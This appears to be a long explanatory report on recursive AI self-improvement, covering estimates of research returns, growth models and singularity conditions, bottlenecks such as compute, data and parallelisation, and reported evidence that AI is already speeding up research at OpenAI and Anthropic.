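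The table includes a row with λ = 1.00 and β = 0.72 because a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they never got in each other's way and also made each other more productive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), the source of the estimates, calls exponents like this unrealistic. Ho and Whitfill hope that their ratio, r, is still about right, because the data can't determine the two exponents separately. With λ lowered to 1 and r kept at 1.39, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17, which makes little difference to a ten-year forecast.

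The starting pace makes a bigger difference, because all the times in the table are proportional to the length of the first doubling. Ho and Whitfill use a slower rate of software progress, a tripling every year, or a doubling every 7.6 months. At that pace, even with λ = 1.40, nine doublings take about 29 months.

### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r from the years when people did nearly all the research. If A grew at a steady rate in those years, the benefit of extra researchers must have cancelled out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Then β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of E, so r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality doubled three times while research effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5.

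Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each field as a proxy for research effort, and compared it with existing estimates of how fast software had improved. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models are between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for reinforcement learning is the widest, from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. Tadepalli collected other published figures, including one for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues:

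| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Forethought | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, and that idea owes a lot to work in computer vision. A count of language papers leaves out that work. Ho and Whitfill could have counted vision papers as well, but most of those have nothing to do with language models.

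They also tried a second method, which uses staff and compute at OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. The logarithm of software efficiency grew by about 1.1 a year, that of compute by 1.3 and that of staff by 0.85. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, because it took up about two-thirds of the research budget. With these figures:

r ≈ 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The two methods therefore put the same field on opposite sides of the threshold. The second method has a similar flaw, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise r.

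The growth of compute probably biases the estimates in the other direction, making r look too high. AI companies increased their computing power several times over during the years the data covers, and some ideas only work at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and fairly small gains otherwise. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, suggests that each new scale of hardware gave researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, which would stop coming if the number of chips stopped growing. If he is right, the estimates count some gains as the result of research alone when they also required more compute.

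Davidson cites evidence of how large this bias could be. OpenAI measured efficiency on the image-recognition test ImageNet at a fixed level of performance, which should remove much of the bias, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of nine. If the bias explained the whole difference, the computer vision estimate of r would fall from 1.26 to about 0.7. That is probably too low, because the two estimates could differ for other reasons, but a bias half as large would still bring r down to about 1.

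The estimates may also be too low, because most of them leave out gains from training after the first stage and from better software around the model.

Tadepalli's estimate is closer to what matters for an automated workforce, because it is based mainly on the compute needed to run models. The main evidence is that the compute needed to reach a fixed score on graduate-level science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, after allowing for better hardware. Pooling this with three estimates based on training gives an efficiency growth rate of 0.92 a year, and dividing by 0.86, the growth rate of research staff, gives 1.07. This means each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Keeping up the pace requires at least a twofold gain, and the margin above that is tiny compared with the errors in the data.

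### Before AI does all the research

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. To cover the period before that, Tadepalli treats AI research as a set of tasks that must all be done. AI progress increases the share of tasks that AI can do and gets more work out of each chip. If only the share of tasks grew, a company would be spreading the same computing power over more and more work. Research would be held up by the tasks people still had to do if only efficiency improved. Each kind of progress has its own returns, and acceleration requires both returns to be above 1.

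Efficiency looks like the weaker of the two, with a central estimate of 1.07 for its returns, compared with 3.45 for the returns on AI's share of the tasks. Tadepalli bases the higher figure on METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks METR uses, which imply that every doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns were above 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for uncertain inputs. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined.

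Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much AI must help with research for progress to accelerate without more chips or staff. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and use "intelligence explosion" only for growth to infinity in a finite time. They take r to be about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. By their figures, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If each point made AI research about 15% more productive, that doubling would roughly double research effort, which is just enough to maintain the pace of progress.

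Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at around 9% a point, based on AI engineers' reports of their own speed-ups. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so progress would slow down if AI companies stopped adding chips and people. However, they think the gain has been increasing. The threshold also depends on r. If r were 1.89, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for language models, the threshold would be about 8% a point, and AI would already have passed it. The two papers measure research effort differently, so this is not evidence that AI has passed the threshold. But it shows that the answer for today's systems depends on r, which researchers know only very roughly.

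### Infinite progress in 19 months?

With λ = 1.40, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period:

4.5 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 19 months

The ninth doubling takes about two weeks and the twentieth less than a day. After 19 months A becomes infinite, which is a mathematical singularity. Chan and colleagues say this is impossible in practice, because people and machines have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware can only work so fast. Ord is not sure anyone in the field believes A would actually become infinite. A model can still be useful if it breaks down near the end, just as exponential growth can describe the start of an epidemic. But Ord also argues that the singularity depends on two modelling choices, the exact form of the equation and the assumption that improvements feed back continuously.

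Ord writes the equation as dA/dt = kA^r, so r in that paper is the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, and not λ/β. Both are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but they are equal only if β is 1 or λ equals β. For example, with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, λ/β is 1.5 and the exponent is 1.2.

The form of the equation matters because growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity. Suppose that dA/dt = A log A. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their work. The growth rate then keeps rising, but only in proportion to the logarithm of A, which is slow enough that A stays finite at every date. If A grew from 10 to 100 in one period, it would reach 10,000 after a second period of the same length and 100 million after a third.

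For any equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), we can test whether A reaches infinity in a finite time by adding up the time each small step takes. A step of size dA takes dA/f(A), and the total from the starting level to infinity is finite if f(A) is A^1.39 and infinite if f(A) is A log A. Ord admits that the in-between case, where growth is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity in a finite time, is narrow, because even slightly diminishing returns could push growth out of it. He would treat it as little more than a footnote if feedback really were continuous.

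### Rounds and generation times

Real feedback happens in rounds, because developers have to find an improvement, train or modify a model, and put that model to work before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the length of a round its generation time. For AI, it could range from seconds for a change to the software around a model to decades for a new way of making chips. If every round took three months, there would be four a year, and four finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

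The theorem is that growth in rounds reaches a singularity if and only if the generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite and A grows without limit over infinitely many rounds. Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time is infinite, so there is no singularity even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If round n instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, the rounds are barely shorter, but the total is finite, at about 100 years. A singularity then follows even if round n adds only 1/n to A.

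Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI theory, gave an early example of the first condition in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on them take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling, the AI systems run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes half a year, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years, after which computers would be infinitely fast.

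This calculation leaves out diminishing returns and the cost of new factories, but even with those set aside, it fails if a doubling has a minimum length. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months. The first four take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start instead of infinitely fast. From then on, their speed multiplies by 16 every year, which is remarkably fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

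Ord thinks it very unlikely that the length of each round of AI improvement can shrink towards zero. Training runs for leading models currently last about three months or more, and quicker improvements, such as better software around a fixed model, would probably run out soon without changes to the model itself. With a limit on how short rounds can get, growth would start at today's pace and accelerate as AI took over more of the research and the rounds got shorter. Once the rounds reached their minimum length, growth would become exponential again, at a much faster rate, if each round still improved AI by the same proportion. It would finally level off as it approached whatever limits apply.

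The theorem also shows why a short doubling time is not enough for a singularity. A one-second round that doubles A has the same doubling time as a two-second round that quadruples it. If the gain per round keeps growing while rounds stay the same length, the doubling time falls towards zero, but A never becomes infinite.

### Fast growth without a singularity

Whether A ever reaches infinity matters little for how dangerous or useful the next few years could be. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year. Or suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on. This pattern never leads to a singularity, but after 12 months the measure would be about 310 times its starting level.

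Progress could be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues' calculation starts at today's pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones might speed up progress at once. Suppose it made research ten times as fast and r was 0.8. The nine doublings that take 75 months in the table would then take 7.5 months, less than half as long as in the accelerating case that starts at today's pace. Over those months, progress would slow from ten times today's pace to nearly three times.

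With λ = 0.8, this burst would require about 18 times as much research labour, far less than the increase from thousands of researchers to millions. But that doesn't make the burst likely, because the model has no limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time, which Ho and Whitfill consider a serious flaw. Even infinitely many excellent researchers could not make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish. Still, the size of the initial jump could affect the first year more than r does.

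Nobody can tell from a short period of data how self-improvement will end. Ord notes that whether growth reaches a singularity depends on the whole path, since slow stretches can offset fast ones and vice versa. Cunningham and colleagues describe how AI could produce a "growth spurt" that then stalls. Suppose training consists of two necessary processes, each taking half of the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress could speed up for a while, but even if that process no longer needed any compute, training would still need half as much as before, so efficiency could at most double.

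### Efficiency is not intelligence

The model works best if A measures how efficiently AI runs. Doubling that efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run, so E = kA holds by definition. If A measures how efficiently developers can train a model, as in most estimates of r, then a higher A makes the researchers more capable but doesn't increase their number. Chan and colleagues have to assume that greater capability can substitute for greater numbers at a fixed rate. They call this assumption potentially questionable, since many weak researchers may not be able to do the work of a brilliant one. Ho and Whitfill say that even infinite copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world.

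Using intelligence instead of efficiency to calculate r could raise or lower it. A small gain in intelligence might be worth many extra researchers, which would raise r. But intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency for the same research effort, which would lower r. Nobody has a good way to tell which effect is larger, partly because intelligence has no agreed scale. The choice of scale can change whether progress counts as faster than exponential. It matters less for whether progress reaches infinity, since a quantity and its logarithm reach infinity at the same time.

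Even an infinite value can mean something ordinary. Ord gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake, which becomes infinite when the system's reliability reaches 100%. Similarly, an AI with an infinite METR time horizon could complete any task of the kind METR tests, however long, but might still be poor at learning new skills or having original ideas. Efficiency, A, could also grow enormously without giving anyone a superintelligence, because even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce good work in fields where no program can score the results.

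## What could slow or stop an intelligence explosion?

The growth model assumes AI research needs only labour. Research also needs computing power, data and time, and some of it still needs people. Any of these could hold back progress even if r is well above 1. Most would delay superintelligence, but few would rule it out permanently.

### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI multiplies the number of researchers while the number of chips stays the same, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

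How much this matters depends on whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. They are substitutes if more thinking can replace experiments, for example through better design or a better choice of what to test. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like taxi drivers and taxis. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more compute per worker. Inputs count as substitutes if σ is above 1 and as complements if it is below 1.

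The standard formula for research effort F, with equal weights on compute K and labour L, is:

F = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. Suppose K and L both start at 1, and AI then raises L to 100 while K stays fixed:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No increase | No increase |
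| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.89 | 7 times | About 300 times |
| 1 | 10 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 30 times | No ceiling |

Any σ below 1 puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling can be so high that it hardly matters for years.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for the growth model. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates under the usual condition that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find over time, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, r has to be high enough to make up for the lack of growth in compute. With a weight of 0.55 on labour, for example, r would have to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Only the highest of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates is above that.

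To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contain 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They analysed the data twice, once with the raw amount of research compute and once with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models.

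| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. One column therefore implies that labour can easily replace compute, and the other that it can't replace it at all. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution. But the largest models also grew, so the price of a full-scale experiment rose faster than wages.

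Neither estimate is strong. The raw-compute result falls below 1 under one method of calculating prices, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar throughout. For the other result, they lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio varied. The 90% estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of nine to one. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody has shown that it was.

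If useful experiments have to be near full scale, better algorithms alone don't solve the problem, because they make experiments and full-scale training more efficient in the same proportion. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could trust results from models a thousandth of the full size, they could run a thousand experiments with the compute of one full-scale experiment. Chan and colleagues say that extrapolating from very small scales already works in some cases, and that more research could improve it. But a one-off improvement would raise the number of experiments only once, while the automated workforce kept growing.

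Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses a compromise formula in which the speed of AI research is labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a company's staff worked four times as fast with the same chips, AI research would go about 2.15 times as fast. The post attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster staff wouldn't affect, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. The exponent on labour could plausibly be from 0.3 to 0.7, which would make research between 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast. The formula is meant for increases of less than about thirtyfold, so it isn't much use for predicting the effect of a jump from thousands of researchers to millions.

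### Data that AI can learn from

Language models learned most of what they know from text that people wrote. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Experts can write extra examples for models to imitate, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a model that is better than they are.

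In mathematics and programming, companies have partly overcome this limit by using synthetic data, which models generate. A model makes many attempts at a problem, a program checks which ones succeeded, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar solutions. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a training procedure, run it and measure whether the resulting model improved. A biologist, by contrast, may have to wait weeks for cells to grow, and the result may still be ambiguous.

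A shortage of data might therefore limit which abilities improve but not stop the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones need to improve for AI research to accelerate. Broad capabilities could lag behind if each further gain in efficiency improved them less than the last. AI could then become superhuman at optimising software while remaining an ordinary doctor or manager, though spillovers from the narrow capabilities could eventually improve the broad ones.

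Fields that rely on slow experiments could also progress faster even if the experiments don't speed up. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI scientists could get more out of existing data. People, perhaps managed by AI scientists, could also run more experiments in parallel, and robots could later take over. Running experiments in parallel should help where many small trials can replace one long one, but it wouldn't shorten a study of how a drug affects people over ten years.

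### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks in AI research almost instantly, and people still have to do the rest. If every task is essential and can't be replaced by more of another, moving all the human researchers to the remaining 10% makes research ten times as fast, and more AI labour won't help. If the tasks can partly replace each other, the limit is much higher. In Tadepalli's model, the ceiling on research effort, compared with a workforce of people alone, is:

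1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli's main value for σ is 0.61, within a range of 0 to 0.83.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

These ceilings assume unlimited AI labour, so they show only how much the tasks left to humans would hold research back. The ceilings rise as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that AI takes over 60% of the remaining human work with each doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, four doublings would leave humans less than 3% of the work they started with.

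In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model a network of industries whose discoveries help one another. They also include an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to a mathematical singularity within six years. Tasks that resist automation don't change this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

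That condition is the weak point because, according to Chan and colleagues, there is no empirical data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they will hold back progress. Tadepalli's estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. But some short tasks may be hard to automate because they need judgment, or what Cunningham and colleagues call "taste". GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days, and none of the models Epoch AI tested met its standard for routine staff work. If the hardest tasks are hard for reasons other than length, models with longer time horizons could still fail at them. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities in particular fields, which could help to locate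 such tasks.

### Time and parallel work

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and researchers can't know exactly how good the model will be until training ends. Chan and colleagues describe two ways to shorten the wait. A company can keep improving one model after its main training, or use more efficient methods to reach the same ability with a shorter run. They don't know how much time either could save. But a decade is long enough for 40 consecutive runs of three months each, so long training runs alone don't rule out superintelligence within ten years.

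A larger workforce can't always speed up R&D. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times. A second team that does the same work as the first adds almost nothing, since two copies of a blueprint are no more useful than one.

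Trammell adds to the standard growth model a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. Suppose a company can run 20 million AI researchers but can organise useful work for only 100,000. The other 19.9 million add nothing until its parallelization technology improves.

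The outcome depends on how fast those methods improve. If they keep up with the growing workforce, the standard results hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation could raise the growth rate once without making growth accelerate indefinitely. So even if software has improved faster than research effort in the past, that is not enough to predict an explosion.

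Even with perfect coordination, experiments would take time because many steps in a training run depend on the results of earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments side by side, but shortening each experiment takes faster chips or better methods. Researchers also can't avoid these sequential steps by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion adjustable numbers could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test.

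New copies of an AI researcher need no training, start with the same knowledge and can share code and records immediately. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AIs could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. Developers could make AI teams more varied, and each AI could also become a better researcher, which would help even if the team couldn't grow.

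Forecasts of rapid progress usually depend on how well extra researchers can work together, which is measured by a parameter called λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 and estimates that AI could bring more than 300 years of technological progress in a decade. It also notes that researchers might divide up the easiest work first, in which case λ would fall as the workforce grew and there would be less progress overall. Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. He proposes giving the same problem to increasingly large groups of agents to see when extra agents stop helping. No one has run that experiment yet, so estimates of this limit are mostly guesswork.

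### Chips, electricity and money

The limits above assume a fixed number of chips, but the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. That rate is hard to sustain for a decade. After five years, the stock would be about 390 times larger, and even if computing power became ten times cheaper in that time, annual spending would have to rise roughly 39-fold. Chan and colleagues note that AI companies already invest a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Unless AI makes the whole economy much larger, growth in the number of chips will probably have to slow within a few years.

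A loss of investor confidence could slow an intelligence explosion by cutting spending, even while the models kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI companies' revenue is growing about threefold a year, but the companies still pay for most of their expansion with outside investment. Electricity shortages and local opposition to data centres have a more gradual effect. A company that is refused a building permit can keep using the chips it already has and may be able to build elsewhere, but its next expansion is delayed.

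AI could also weaken these limits. If it raises output, it helps pay for more chips, and it can help design better ones. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each feedback loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops that include hardware look stronger because they don't depend on a fixed stock of chips. They are also slower because they require building factories, so they matter less in the first year or two.

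### Do language models lack something essential?

Some critics think that today's approach will stall however much compute and data it gets. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that human-level intelligence needs a "world model", which lets a system predict the results of its actions. He thinks that predicting text is a poor way to acquire one. Gary Marcus thinks that neural networks generalise unreliably and should be combined with explicit symbols and rules. François Chollet distinguishes skill from intelligence, which he measures by how efficiently a system learns new skills. A model could pass every exam covered by its training data and still be unintelligent in his sense.

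LeCun has also argued that errors accumulate as a model generates text. If each token had a 0.1% chance of ruining the answer, a 5,000-token answer would be correct less than 1% of the time (0.999^5000 ≈ 0.7%), and long projects would almost always fail. But agents can find and repair many of their own errors, which is why GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take people about a week.

The ARC-AGI-3 results are harder to reconcile with the claim that language models can't learn how an unfamiliar world works. The best scores on these games rose from under 1% in early 2026 to well over 50% by September, even in the set-up that gave Astra less help, so Astra must have worked out many of the rules for itself. But the games are small worlds with fixed rules, so the scores don't show that Astra could predict what happens in a kitchen or a hospital.

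Today's agents combine language models with programs that follow exact rules, such as code interpreters and the proof checker Lean. This supports Marcus's case for combining the two, but it also means that companies can do so without abandoning language models.

AI assistants may still lack the ability to learn continually, since no test has shown that one can learn a job over months. In AI research, a company could partly make up for this by training each new model on records of the previous model's work. But the models would then learn from that work every few months instead of every day, which might be too slow to develop the kind of judgment that researchers build over years.

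Even if language models lack something essential, they could still lead to superintelligence indirectly if they are good enough at AI research to help discover a better approach. But if that discovery requires the missing ability, people would have to make it themselves, and nobody can predict how long that would take.

### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people to adopt those products. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners rearranged the buildings and the work to suit them. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.

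Surveys of companies also show that better models don't quickly change how most firms work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten said AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. These answers may miss informal use by employees, and the executives could be wrong about the future.

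This argument is weaker against an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which can use its models in its own research as soon as they are ready, without waiting for hospitals or banks to adopt them. Experts disagree about how much this will change research. *When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues) reports on a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. It describes some observers who expect fully automated research and rapid acceleration, and others who see AI in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools".

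Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article in November 2025 with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superintelligent. The two groups agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future, but they disagreed about how likely that was.

Slow adoption could also delay superintelligence itself. If customers take years to find profitable uses for AI, companies will have less revenue to spend on chips, and investors may lose patience.

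### Delays, caps and delayed effects

Only a few of the limits could stop AI from ever reaching superintelligence. A limit on the speed of research doesn't limit how capable AI can eventually become. Suppose the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute is 0.5, so that fixed compute keeps research at no more than twice today's speed. Ten years could still bring up to 20 years of progress at the current pace, or less if ideas get harder to find.

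| Limit | Delays superintelligence | Could cap AI's abilities | Delays its effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for experiments | Yes, especially if σ is below 1 | No | Indirectly |
| Data and feedback | Yes | Yes, in fields where nobody can check the answers | Yes, where progress needs physical experiments |
| Tasks only people can do | Yes, until AI can do them | Only if some stay out of reach | Yes |
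| Long experiments and coordination | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chips, electricity, money and local opposition | Yes | No | Yes |
| An ability that language models lack | Yes, if researchers can find a way to add it | Yes, if they can't | Indirectly |
| Physical limits of computation | No, unless they are close | Yes, at an unknown level | No |
| Slow adoption | Only by reducing revenue and investment | No | Yes, and this is its main effect |

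## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. METR estimates that the company's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous nineteen months, and it attributes most of the current acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the published version. People still choose the research directions, and AI agents do much worse when they have to invent a useful method themselves.

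### Usage, output and progress

AI companies publish figures on usage, output and progress, which are easy to confuse. Usage is how much their staff run AI agents, measured in hours or money. Output is what research teams produce, such as code and experiments. Progress is how much better the resulting models are. Usage can rise without much extra output if the agents often fail, and output can rise without faster progress if the extra experiments test poor ideas.

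At Anthropic, code output has grown by a larger multiple than the pace of model improvement. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic's researchers thought they got about four times as much done as they would have without AI. METR estimates that the company's models improved about twice as fast.

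Cunningham and colleagues use an economic model to explain why the multiples should shrink. Code is only part of a researcher's work, research depends on compute as well as labour, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. Their estimate of how much research speeds up as models improve depends on engineers' reports, so it is only as accurate as the engineers' judgment.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

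OpenAI has published the most detail about usage. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every human workday. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. In mid-August the median researcher, ranked by usage, used more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that by November some researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day.

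An hour of agent time could produce more than an hour of a person's time, or nothing if the agent spends it on a mistake, so OpenAI hasn't necessarily quadrupled its research staff in effect. Agents also need help with longer jobs. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

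OpenAI also reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown a lot as well, so agents can't account for the whole increase. Several teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This is a smaller piece of evidence, but it is harder to explain by extra computing power.

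OpenAI concluded that it had met its September deadline for an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company expects overall progress to lag behind the figures for code and experiments, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

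By November it was clearer which tasks were hard for AI agents. Udinmwen reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) counts lines of code, experiments and the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index as outputs, but only the index measures whether the models got better.

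Anthropic's figures mostly measure output. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Code per engineer rose eightfold, which Anthropic says is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the extra work is work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid an engineer to spend four years on them, so the fixes were worth less to it than that much of an engineer's time.

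Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that researchers who produce eight times as much code are still more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. If a researcher's output is code^⅓ × everything else^⅔, then eight times the code, with no more of anything else, would double the output. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Many Anthropic employees think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and is roughly as good today, so the quality condition may hold. But models may still write longer programs than people would for the same job.

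Anthropic also measures its models' research skills directly. It gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

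A test of judgment had a less dramatic result. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's own choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic only chose moments when the researcher had gone wrong, the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, because both models were tested on the same moments.

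### Do people know how much AI helps them?

The fourfold figure comes from a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff in March 2026. The median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

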